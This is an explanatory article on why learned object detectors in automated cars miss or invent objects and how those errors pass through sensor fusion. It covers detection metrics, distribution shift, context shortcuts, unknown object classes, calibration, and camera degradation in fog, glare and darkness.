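# Unreliable object detection in self-driving cars and its effect on sensor fusion

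## How an automated car builds a picture of its surroundings

An automated car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The software must continuously track the vehicles, people, obstacles, lane lines, signs and signals around the car. Cameras, lidar (ranging by laser), radar and ultrasonic sensors supply the raw data, and each type of sensing is called a modality. Detectors are models trained on large sets of labelled recordings to find objects and road features in this data. Sensor fusion combines the evidence from several sensors into a world model, which is a continuously updated estimate of the objects, free space and road layout around the car.

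Detectors work well on input that resembles their training data but can fail abruptly on other input. A detector may fail to report a real person (a miss) or report a person who does not exist (a ghost). Either error can pass through fusion into the world model and then affect steering and braking. A second sensor may correct the error or share it, depending on the error's cause and the stage at which the car combines its data.

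### From a pedestrian to the brakes

Suppose a person steps out from between two parked cars, 40 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 50 km/h. The car covers nearly 14 metres every second, so it will reach the person in just under three seconds unless it slows down.

At first the car's computers hold only measurements: a patch of pixels, a cluster of laser returns, perhaps a few radar echoes. These arrive at different rates. The research cars that recorded nuScenes, a public driving dataset on which many researchers test their detectors, captured 12 camera images, 13 radar scans and 20 lidar sweeps per second (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, *nuScenes*, 2019). A detector uses the measurements to report a pedestrian of a certain size at a certain place. Fusion merges the evidence from the different sensors so that the world model holds one pedestrian and not three. Tracking links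 the new report to earlier ones to build a track, the record of one object over time with its position, velocity, class and probability of existing. Prediction extends the track a few seconds into the future. The planner then chooses a path and speed that avoid the predicted positions, and the car brakes.

*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) describes this division of labour as the typical modular pipeline, in which trajectory planning uses the output of object detection. Newer systems separate the stages less sharply. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the American robotaxi company Waymo, describes a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces both a list of objects and a set of embeddings, which are learned numerical summaries of the scene. A second network uses both to predict what other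 road users will do and to propose trajectories for the car, and a separate layer checks those trajectories before the car follows them. The stages are still recognisable, but the embeddings let information pass between them without first being converted into a list of objects.

Speed matters at every stage. A system that waits for more evidence before reporting a pedestrian uses up braking distance. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov used almost exactly the case above, an object appearing from behind a parked car, to explain in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* why the company keeps a fast fusion module alongside a slower model that reasons about the whole scene.

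### What the four kinds of sensor measure

A camera measures the light that arrives from each direction. It is the only one of the four sensors that records colour, which makes it the main source of information about traffic lights, signs and painted markings. Its useful range depends on the lens, the resolution and the light. A single camera does not measure distance. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* (Viktor and Kiss, 2026) explains that software has to infer depth from motion or with a trained model, and that these estimates are uncertain in scale because a small object nearby can produce the same image as a large one far away.

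Lidar emits laser pulses and times their return. For the pedestrian at 40 metres, the round trip takes about a quarter of a microsecond, and half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. The measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points, commonly reaching up to 200 metres according to Viktor and Kiss. Lidar does not record colour, so it cannot distinguish a red light from a green one, and most automotive types do not measure speed directly. The points thin out quickly with distance. In the nuScenes recordings, Caesar and colleagues found up to 12,000 points on an object 3 metres away, but no more than about 100 at 80 metres.

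Radar emits radio waves and measures an object's distance and speed together. It gets the speed from the Doppler effect, the change in frequency that motion causes. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Viktor and Kiss, 2026) divides automotive radars into short-range units that reach 30 metres, medium-range units that reach 80 metres and long-range units that reach 250 metres. Newer imaging radars reach beyond 300 metres. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) points out that radar measures only radial velocity, which is the velocity along the line between the sensor and the object. The walking speed of a pedestrian crossing straight in front of the car therefore contributes almost nothing to the reading. The radars on the nuScenes cars also gave no height information, which newer "4D" radars add. Radar's spatial resolution remains coarser than that of a camera or lidar.

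Ultrasonic sensors measure distance by timing the echo of a sound pulse. They work over roughly 1 to 5 metres, so they cannot detect the pedestrian at 40 metres. They also indicate direction poorly and are used mainly for parking.

Automated cars differ widely in the sensors they carry. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars on its sixth-generation system, with overlapping fields of view that extend up to 500 metres. According to Waymo (2026), lidar and radar provide the necessary redundancy when a camera's view is limited. For them to detect a pedestrian the camera misses, their laser pulses and radio waves must reach the pedestrian, and the software that processes the signals must recognise what they have hit.

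### Objects and road features

Fong and colleagues define 3D object detection as locating objects in space and classifying them, for a predefined set of object classes. Those classes can omit new kinds of vehicle. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) notes that when electric scooters appeared in cities, many detection datasets had no class for them, and a detector would generally label the rider a pedestrian.

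Lane lines, kerbs and crossings are long or flat, so boxes around them are of little use, and the nuScenes maps represent road elements as points, lines and polygons instead. For signs and traffic lights, the car needs the speed limit or the colour as well as the position, and must know which lane it applies to. Traffic cones are both objects and road features. nuScenes includes cones and barriers in its ten object classes, but a row of cones also moves the edge of the drivable lane. If the detector misses a few of them, the car may misjudge where the road goes as well as what is on it.

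Researchers also use other measures to evaluate how well a system detects road features. Some lane-detection studies report the mean and maximum deviation from the true line in metres, according to *EPSM* (2025). A good object-detection score is therefore no evidence that the same car can find its lane.

### What a detector reports

An object detector usually reports a box, a class and a confidence score, but production systems report more. In *HiLO* (Osterburg, Albers and colleagues, 2025), each object in a sensor's list has a position, length, width, velocity, heading, class and uncertainty estimate. It also has an existence score for whether anything is there and a classification score for whether the label is right. An obstacle can therefore have a high existence score even when its classification as a cyclist is quite uncertain.

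The scores often can't be read as probabilities. Abrecht and colleagues warn that the confidence values of neural networks are typically poorly calibrated, so a detector that gives a score of 0.9 is not necessarily right nine times in ten.

Detectors produce many low-scoring candidates, and the system discards those below a threshold. Raising the threshold can remove ghosts but can also cause more misses. For example, suppose a detector produces six candidates on a street with four pedestrians. Four candidates are real, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, and two are ghosts, with scores of 0.70 and 0.40. Precision is the share of the candidates kept that are real, and recall is the share of the real pedestrians whose candidates are kept.

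| Threshold | Reports kept | Misses | Ghosts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

No threshold eliminates both false detections and missed objects. A low threshold makes the car brake for nonexistent pedestrians, which annoys passengers and can cause rear-end collisions, while a high one makes it keep driving towards real people. Osterburg and colleagues tuned the existence threshold of their classical fusion methods separately for each sensor, because equal scores from a camera and a radar are not equally strong evidence that an object exists. Lowering the threshold cannot recover an object for which the detector produced no candidate.

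### Mean average precision and what it hides

Researchers use average precision (AP) to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) defines AP as the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the example, precision is 1.00 when the detector finds the first and second pedestrians, 0.75 at the third and 0.67 at the fourth. Each step covers a quarter of the recall axis, so the AP is the mean of the four values, about 0.85. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP over all classes. If the same detector had an AP of 0.95 for cars and 0.45 for cyclists, its mAP would be (0.85 + 0.95 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.75.

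A detector can therefore have a respectable score of 0.75 and still be poor at finding cyclists. Caesar and colleagues found a similar effect in real results when they compared PointPillars, a lidar detector, with MonoDIS, a camera detector. The two had almost the same mAP, at 30.5% and 30.4%, but PointPillars had a much higher AP on pedestrians (59.7% against 37.0%) and a much lower one on bicycles (1.1% against 24.5%). Both detectors are long out of date, but mAP is still an average over classes and can still hide such differences.

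nuScenes counts a detection as correct if its centre lies close enough to the centre of the real object, and averages the AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. At the 4-metre limit, a pedestrian detected 3.5 metres from their true position still counts as found, even though 3.5 metres can be the distance between the pavement and the middle of the lane.

Average precision (AP) gives every object in a class equal weight, so a parked car 70 metres behind counts as much as a braking car 10 metres ahead. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* criticises AP for ignoring where objects are and whether they could interfere with the vehicle, and *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) considers a version that gives closer objects more weight. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025)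 proposes a score that penalises missed objects more heavily at higher speeds. In one scenario, a detector had a precision of 0.82 but a safety score of 0.14.

mAP is also blind to timing. Ten misses scattered over a minute cost the same as ten in a row, although the ten in a row may hide a pedestrian for the whole approach. For this reason nuScenes has a separate tracking measure for the longest gap in each track. Since 2020 it has also measured how much a planner's decisions differ when it receives a detector's output instead of human labels, which is closer to what matters on the road. mAP remains useful for ranking detectors on the same test data, but it should not be read as a probability of driving safely.

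### Two ways of combining sensors

In object-level fusion, also called late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the car combines their reports. It first decides which reports refer to the same object, then merges them, usually giving more weight to the report with the smaller stated uncertainty. Manufacturers often have little choice but to use this method. *Cross-Level Sensor Fusion with Object Lists via Transformer for 3D Object Detection* (Liu, Zhang and Shen, 2025) notes that "smart" sensors such as Mobileye's cameras and Continental's radars process their data internally and output only object lists.

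In feature-level fusion, also called deep fusion, a neural network combines the sensors' internal representations before it reports any object. Many such networks align the data on a bird's-eye view, a top-down grid around the car. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) calls feature-level fusion the most widely used approach in multi-sensor fusion. (A further option, data-level fusion, merges the raw or lightly processed measurements.)

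Object-level fusion can lose weak evidence that feature-level fusion keeps. Suppose the camera and radar detectors each give a pedestrian a score of 0.3, and both thresholds are 0.5. Object-level fusion receives two empty lists and has nothing to combine. A feature-level network receives both faint signals and may detect the pedestrian by combining them. This is one reason object-level fusion depends so heavily on the accuracy of the individual detectors, which *RadarXFormer* (2026) identifies as a weakness. Object-level fusion can also match the wrong reports to each other, because an object list contains so little detail.

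On the other hand, separate reports can be checked against each other. If the lidar detector reports a pedestrian and the camera detector does not, engineers can see the disagreement and trace it to one branch. A feature-level network may have no separate detections to compare, and bad data from one sensor enters the shared representation directly. Osterburg and colleagues warn that a system that depends on feature data from every sensor can be less robust to sensor errors. In the review by Viktor and Kiss, feature-level methods most often have the highest benchmark accuracy, while object-level methods are better at isolating faults. Benchmark accuracy under normal conditions therefore does not reliably show which design copes better when a detector fails.

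### What brittleness means

Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change in the input that a person would find minor or manageable. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) notes that it was already a well-known shortcoming of 1980s expert systems, which could fail just beyond the edge of their expertise. Abrecht and colleagues define it more narrowly for neural networks, where changes that leave the local meaning of the input intact may cause large changes in the prediction. Their examples include changes in lighting, weather and sensor noise, as well as deliberate attacks. In tests that combined a tampered stop sign with severe glare, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that even small changes in the sun's height could greatly affect detection of the sign.

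Brittleness differs from a hardware fault. A camera with a broken cable delivers a corrupted image or none at all, which conventional diagnostics can often detect, whereas a brittle detector may fail even when every component is working as designed. Abrecht and colleagues place brittleness under ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards in an otherwise fault-free system. Dirt on a lens is a borderline case because the electronics are intact and a person could still make out the scene, but the detector may not be able to.

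A detector can be brittle even if its average error is low. Suppose that detector A misses 6% of pedestrians in all conditions, while detector B misses 2% in ordinary light but 60% when the sun is low, and low sun makes up 5% of the test data. B's overall miss rate is 4.9%, which is lower than A's, but B is the brittle detector. If A's misses are scattered from frame to frame, a tracker can fill in many of them, whereas B's misses are clustered and can continue for as long as the car is driving towards the sun.

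Detectors can also be brittle within a few seconds of ordinary video. Abrecht and colleagues describe detectors that report an object only sporadically, or with a sharply varying score, although the scene hardly changes between frames. The tracker or fusion component that receives these reports must determine whether a pedestrian detected a moment ago has gone or the detector has missed them.

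## Why learned detectors fail on unfamiliar input

During training, a program compares the detector's output for each recorded frame with human labels and adjusts the detector's parameters to reduce the difference. Training works in much the same way for camera images, lidar point clouds and radar data, so its weaknesses appear in all three.

### What training minimises

The loss ℓ is a number that measures how far the detector's output for one frame is from the labels. Training searches for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over N frames:

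L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the sensor data of frame i, yᵢ is its labels and f(xᵢ; θ) is the detector's output. If a share p of the frames contains a rare class, the average splits into two parts:

L = (1 − p) × L(common) + p × L(rare)

Suppose wheelchair users appear in 0.01% of frames and the detector misses all of them. Its average loss is 5 on those frames and 0.2 on the rest. The rare frames contribute only 0.0001 × 5 = 0.0005 to an overall average loss of about 0.2. Learning to detect every wheelchair user would lower the overall loss by about 0.25%, and so would drawing slightly better boxes around parked cars. A large network may still memorise the rare frames, but this does little to help it detect the next wheelchair user, who appears at a different angle.

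Developers can give rare frames more weight or repeat them. However, a million frames contain only about 100 with a wheelchair user, and repeating those frames adds no new views. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) notes that one such method, which repeats lidar sweeps containing rare objects and pastes those objects into other scenes, works well for moderately rare classes such as bicycles but does little for strollers and debris.

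Ma and colleagues retrained established detectors on 18 classes of the nuScenes dataset, in which the most common class has 1,670 times as many labelled objects as the rarest. CCF, a camera-lidar detector from 2026, reached 79.8% mAP on classes with more than 50,000 labelled objects and 9.2% on classes with fewer than 5,000. CenterPoint, a lidar detector, had an AP of 0.1% on children and strollers. The standard nuScenes score does not show this weakness because it merges children with adults in one pedestrian class and leaves strollers out. In some of these errors, the detector finds the object but gives it the wrong label, most often that of the most common class in its group, such as labelling a child as an adult. The car can still brake for a mislabelled child, but it may predict the child's movements badly.

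### Distribution shift

A low average loss on test frames is good evidence of how a detector will perform on the road only if the frames it receives there are similar and occur in similar proportions. This condition fails under distribution shift, when the joint distribution P(x, y) of sensor data x and labels y differs between training and use. The sensor data may change because the car moves to another city or gets a new camera. The mix of objects may also change, such as when the car drives where cyclists are far more common. In either case, the average training loss does not limit how high the loss can be on the road.

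*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) measured how changes in a driving simulator affected networks that drive from camera images. These networks are not detectors, so the figures are only a rough guide here. Moving from rural to urban scenes and moving from day to night each lowered performance by about 31%, and swapping the other road users lowered it by about 10%. Changing scene and time together could lower performance by less than the sum of their separate effects, while changing season and time together often lowered it by more. Testing one change at a time is therefore a poor way to predict the effect of several at once.

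### Context and other shortcuts

Training rewards any feature that predicts the labels, whether or not it belongs to the object. If most buses in the training data appear on wide roads, a wide road becomes evidence for a bus. Such a feature, called a shortcut, may be a background, a neighbouring object or a surface texture, and it fails when the association no longer holds.

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested detectors by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them into others. The photographs came from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes on which the detectors had been trained. In a photograph of a living room, a detector missed a pasted elephant in some positions and labelled it a "chair" in another. The elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book elsewhere in the room.

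The researchers then moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. In 20.6% of positions, the detections of the original objects changed substantially. Many of these changes occurred because the pasted object covered other objects, and the figure fell to 4.5% when it covered none.

In a further test, the interference came from pixels that were not part of the object, both inside and outside its bounding box. A detector labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra, and blanking everything outside the cat's box did not correct the label. When the researchers also blanked the background inside the box, the label became "cat". Random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

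Pasting leaves sharp edges that do not occur in ordinary photographs, and Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledged that these might cause some of the errors. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) addressed this objection with blended edges and a separate test on unedited photographs. The study covered five detectors, including the recent YOLO26 and RF-DETR. Placing single objects on new natural backgrounds increased misses by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, but reduced ghosts.

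Most of the lost objects had no well-placed candidate box. On the least typical backgrounds, the share of objects with at least one such box fell by 22.5%, while the average score of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the score threshold would therefore recover few of these misses.

In the unedited photographs, detectors missed objects 29% to 66% more often in the least typical scenes than in scenes of medium typicality. Object size and crowding may explain part of that difference, since real scenes vary in more than their background. The photographs were also not driving data. Still, the edited and unedited tests found an effect in the same direction, and the 2018 weakness persists in current detectors.

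Developers cannot solve the problem by removing all context, because context is often useful. Ma and colleagues tried classifying each lidar detection from a cropped camera image, and mAP fell from 39.2% to 34.0%. They suggest that it fell because the cropped images lacked the surroundings that help to identify an object.

### Objects outside the class list

A detector trained on ten classes is "structurally incapable" of reporting an eleventh (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026, *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*). When an unknown object appears, the detector may either give it a known label with a score above the threshold or ignore it (*FindMeIfYouCan*, 2025).

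The output layer affects whether a detector mislabels an unfamiliar object or misses it. In some detectors, the scores for all classes and for background must add up to 1, so the detector has to label a horse-drawn carriage as a car, a truck, some other listed class or background. In others, each class has an independent score, so all the scores for the carriage can be low, and the system then treats it as background. Training also encourages detectors to miss unfamiliar objects, because any unlabelled object in the training frames counts as background.

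*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) warned that networks often label unknown objects as known ones with high confidence, and *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) cites a formal study that found the same in leading detectors. *CODA* (2022) collected 1,500 real driving scenes with unusual objects, such as a dog crossing a street. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets had an average recall of at most 12.8% on these scenes. The dashcam videos in *COOOL* (2024) include kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke.

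Open-vocabulary detectors are the main attempt to remove the fixed list. They learn from large collections of images with text, and a user tells them what to look for in words. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tested several of them on 179 photographs, each with one labelled object, such as a toy, on the road. Faster R-CNN, a conventional detector, missed 142 of the 179 objects. The results of two open-vocabulary detectors depended heavily on the wording of the prompt:

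| Prompt | Grounding DINO: misses | Grounding DINO: false reports | YOLO-World: misses | YOLO-World: false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 25 | 1,888 | 157 | 0 |
| "object on the street" | 17 | 2,033 | 46 | 197 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 61 | 1,562 | 170 | 1 |
| "something on the street" | 79 | 2,400 | 139 | 71 |

With every prompt, Grounding DINO found far more of the objects than Faster R-CNN, but it also produced around ten or more false detections per photograph. Some of these may be real but unlabeled objects, and the score threshold was only 0.1, but a car could not brake for all of them. In further tests with computer-generated objects, an object's position affected detection more than what the object was.

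Deniz and Koçyiğit tested a newer model, SAM3, which outlines every instance of a named object in an image. With no training on nuScenes, it found and correctly named 84% of the objects within range. Its results also depended on the prompt's wording, as "person" also picked out people on billboards, which "pedestrian" avoided. When the researchers used lidar to turn the outlines into 3D boxes, the system reached 29.8% mAP, half the 59.6% of a conventionally trained lidar detector. Imprecise boxes caused the largest part of the gap, but even with better boxes the system still confused classes and gave poorly calibrated scores.

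Adding a class to an open-vocabulary detector takes only a new prompt, but someone has to think of the word beforehand, and each extra prompt adds computing time. Objects that no prompt names can still get a wrong label. *OOVDet* (2026) shows an open-vocabulary baseline that often gives such objects a label from the prompts with high confidence.

In *WayPOP*, Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026) inserted 3D models of about 670 unusual objects into real Waymo recordings. They found "substantial limitations" in current methods, both in locating unknown objects and in following them over time and between cameras. The inserted objects are stationary computer renderings, so the test may not match real debris exactly, but it is closer to driving than a set of single photographs. The results suggest that a longer and more flexible vocabulary has not yet solved the problem.

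### Odd poses, small shifts and overlapping boxes

A familiar object can be unfamiliar input if it is seen from an unusual angle. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li et al., 2018) tested Inception-v3, an image classifier, on images made from 3D models of 30 vehicles and street objects. The classifier correctly labelled 83% of the images that showed the objects from common viewpoints. When rotations, positions and distances were chosen at random, the median share of correct labels per object fell to 3.09%. Turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could change its label. The object detector YOLOv3 also failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong.

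The 3.09% figure is not a failure rate for driving, since most random poses never occur on a road, though some, such as overturned trucks, do. Training on the difficult poses did not help much with other objects of the same class, which suggests that the network had learned particular views rather than the object's shape.

Newer detectors have the same weakness. When Zlotnikov and colleagues rotated objects within photographs, the five detectors they tested kept an average of only about 57% of their original AP. Ollikka (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that most of the networks and vision-language models tested were brittle on such images, but that Gemini 1.5 was very robust. People also did well, but when the researchers shortened the viewing time, they did about as badly as the networks. Recognising an object in an odd pose may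 take longer, which is a problem for a detector that must respond within a fraction of a second.

Small sideways shifts can also matter, because many networks reduce an image's resolution. A network that keeps every second value in the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gets 0, 0, 0, but if the pattern moves by one pixel, it gets 1, 1, 1. The effect is usually weaker in real networks, which combine many filters, but Rosenfeld and colleagues cite evidence that small shifts can change an output dramatically. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, cut the image into square patches. *Harmformer* (2024) explains that a shifted object falls across the patches differently, so the network's response does not simply shift with it.

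A redesigned transformer in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) classified images consistently about 99% of the time when they were shifted by a fraction of a pixel, but it needed more computation. Changes in position seem to be a smaller problem than rotation on average. The detectors in *ContextShift* kept about 94% of their average precision when objects moved within the scene.

A detector can also miss objects after the network has produced its boxes. Detectors often produce several boxes for one object, and many systems remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression. The software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. It usually measures overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area. Suppose two pedestrians have boxes of equal height, each 10 pixels wide, and one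 box is 3 pixels to the right of the other. The overlap is 7/13, or 0.54. If the limit is 0.5, the software deletes the box with the lower score, and the detector misses that pedestrian.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that suppression can also spread a change across the image. If an obstruction removes one box, a second box that the first would have suppressed can survive and suppress a third. DETR-family detectors skip this step because they are trained to output one box per object. Three of the five detectors in *ContextShift* belong to that family, and they also missed many more objects on unfamiliar backgrounds, so removing the suppression step does not remove the dependence on context.

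### Confidence calibration

To measure how far a detector's scores are from how often it is right, researchers sort n detections into B bins by score and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |s_b − π_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, s_b is their average score and π_b is their precision. For example, suppose a detector produces 100 detections on familiar data and 100 with the same scores on shifted data:

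| Average score | Detections | Precision, familiar data | Gap | Precision, shifted data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

On familiar data the error is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.08, or 8%. On shifted data it is 16% with identical scores, so each score is weaker evidence.

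*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with ten kinds of artificial damage to nuScenes data. The calibration error rose from 8.6% to 13.0% for a camera detector and from 15.5% to 22.5% for a lidar detector. The increase was much larger in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), where a classifier of handwritten and street-number digits had an error of 1.5% on familiar data and 16.2% on a different set of digits.

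Calibration worsens on unfamiliar input because the detector learns how scores relate to correctness from its training data, and the average loss does not penalise high scores on input missing from that data. Engineers can correct the scores after training with a function fitted to labelled examples, for instance one that turns every 0.9 into 0.8. But the function corrects a given score in the same way on all data, even though the right correction changes with the data. The best standard method in *Query2Uncertainty* reduced the camera detector's calibration error to 3.0% on familiar data, but the error rose to 7.4% on damaged data, which was still better than with no correction.

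Adjusting the correction according to how familiar each detection looked reduced the error slightly further, to 7.2%. It helped more when the researchers trained and calibrated a detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error was 3.6%, compared with 5.1% with the standard correction. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that shifted data can make scores too low as well as too high, and that recalibration is difficult without labels from the new conditions.

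Calibration error also covers only the objects that a detector reports, so a detector that misses half of all pedestrians can have a calibration error of zero if its scores for the other half are accurate. Good calibration makes scores more useful to the components that receive them, but it does not prevent misses.

### Whether more data and larger models solve the problem

There is good evidence for part of the common view that these failures are limited to small models trained on narrow data and will shrink as models and datasets grow. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) compared six families of open-vocabulary detectors on degraded images. In one family, the smallest version kept about 50% of its score on heavily pixelated images, and the largest kept about 84%. Across all the detectors, robustness correlated strongly with model size (0.66 to 0.78) but only weakly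 to moderately with the amount of pretraining data (0.22 to 0.42). The larger models often had a different network design too, and Pathak and colleagues consider the design of the part that processes the image more important than size alone.

In the simulator tests of *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, driving networks built on foundation models (large models trained on broad data for many uses) stayed above 85% under three simultaneous changes, while the other networks fell below 50%.

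Training on broader data also helps with rare objects. When Ma and colleagues combined CenterPoint's lidar boxes with the output of an image detector pretrained on much larger datasets, mAP on the rarest classes rose from 3.5% to 29.2%. With perfect image labels, mAP would have reached 73.6%, so better image detectors could still bring a large gain.

A larger model can have a higher average score but still be worse at detecting some kinds of objects. In *Beyond Boundaries* (2025), Grounding DINO scored 34.3% mAP on foggy street scenes without training on them, while a smaller detector trained on clear street scenes scored 29.6%. But Grounding DINO was worse at detecting pedestrians (33.4% against 38.9%) and much worse at detecting riders (16.7% against 39.3%). Its higher average came mainly from trucks, trains, buses and motorcycles. The smaller detector might therefore be the safer choice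 for a car, despite its lower average.

The kind of data often matters more than the amount. The best open-vocabulary detector in *Unleashing the Capabilities of Large Vision-Language Models for Intelligent Perception* (2026) scored 28.9% on roadside objects in Wuhan without local training and 83.1% after it. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) selected unusual examples for labelling, such as vehicles with irregular shapes, and improved detection of rare objects by about 31%. Zlotnikov and colleagues added about 11,000 edited images to a YOLO detector's training data, an increase of about 9%. Misses fell by 9% to 21%, depending on the type of editing. Each method requires someone to identify the weakness first, or at least a way to search for it.

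Large models are also slow. *Detect Anything in Real Time* (2026) converted SAM3 into a detector that reached 55.8% AP at 15.8 frames per second with four classes. A smaller network trained to imitate part of it ran at 45 frames per second, but its AP was 38.7%. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 0.9 metres between frames at the slower rate and 0.3 metres at the faster one. An automated car may also have a dozen cameras to process at once, so its manufacturer may have to choose a smaller, less accurate model.

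## How camera detection fails

Light from a pedestrian passes through the air, the windscreen or lens cover, and the lens before it reaches the camera's sensor. Each pixel collects light for a fraction of a second, and the camera's electronics convert the amounts into a limited range of brightness values. The detector receives only these values. Glare, darkness, fog, water and movement can remove or distort information before it reaches the detector.

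### From light to pixels

Fog scatters light out of the path between an object and the camera, and scatters daylight into it. In the standard Koschmieder model, the brightness I that reaches the camera is

I = J e^(−βd) + A (1 − e^(−βd))

Here J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance and β measures how dense the fog is. The fog adds the same amount of light to a pedestrian as to a wall just behind them, so the contrast between the two comes only from the term with J. With β = 0.02 per metre, 37% of the contrast remains at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres.

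A raindrop on the lens cover blurs part of the image by bending light from other parts of the scene onto the pixels behind it. Unlike falling rain, the drop can cover the same pixels for several seconds, so a detector may miss the same object in many consecutive frames. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) cites tests in which dirt, raindrops and fog significantly degraded camera-based bird's-eye-view (BEV) perception.

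A pixel can hold only a limited amount of light. When a low sun fills a pixel, the pixel records white, whatever the colour of the object there. The camera can shorten its exposure to avoid this, but a pedestrian in the shade may then appear almost black. The same problem occurs at a tunnel exit, where the exposure may take several frames to adjust. Many automotive cameras reduce the problem by combining long and short exposures, but this does not remove sunlight that scatters inside the lens.

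At night, a camera collects too little light. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies randomly by about √N, so the noise is 1% of the signal for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves across the image. When a car turns at 20 degrees per second, the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shifts by about 350 pixels per second. The resulting blur is less than half a pixel in a 1-millisecond daylight exposure but 7 pixels in a 20-millisecond night exposure, and a pedestrian 40 metres away is only about 12 pixels wide.

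### Lost information and unused information

A detector can miss a pedestrian because the image lacks the necessary information or because the detector fails to use it. The information is lost if images of the scene with and without the pedestrian differ by no more than the noise. No detector can tell such images apart, so fixing the failure requires better optics, more light or another sensor. If the images differ by more than the noise, the information is present but unused, and better training can help the detector use it.

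Fog can cause either problem, depending on its density. The real fog in DENSE, a dataset from northern Europe, has a visibility of 20 to 100 metres, according to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025). Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which makes β about 3 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast, which a well-trained detector may be able to use. At a visibility of 20 metres, the same object keeps less than 0.1%, which is less than one step on a 256-level brightness scale.

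Total loss of the camera view is not rare in recordings made for bad-weather research. *RAF* (2026) sorted the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a dataset with camera, lidar and radar data, by the state of the camera image. In 9 of them, snow, rain or fog covered the whole image, leaving no objects visible. Another 28 had both covered and visible areas.

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that camera detectors leave some information unused. The researchers added artificial damage to the nuScenes test images, then retrained five multi-camera detectors with similar damage in the training data. They measured performance with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1. Half of the score is mAP, and the other half reflects errors in position, size, heading, velocity and other attributes.

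Retraining the detector BEVFormer raised its score in artificial snow from 0.186 to 0.381, compared with 0.517 on clean images. With motion blur, the score rose from 0.270 to 0.403. The damaged images must therefore have contained information that the original network did not use. With whole cameras removed, retraining raised the score only from 0.315 to 0.327, because it could not restore the missing views.

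### Why distance from one camera is an estimate

An object of height H at distance Z produces an image of height h = fH/Z, where f is the focal length in pixels. Software can solve this for the distance:

Z = fH/h

The software can measure a person's height in the image, h, but it has to assume their real height, H. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.60 metres tall and 50 metres away is 32 pixels high in the image. If the software assumes a height of 1.76 metres, which is 10% too much, it calculates a distance of 55 metres. The distance error is 10% at any range, so the software places a person 50 metres away 5 metres too far back, and a person 20 metres away 2 metres too far back.

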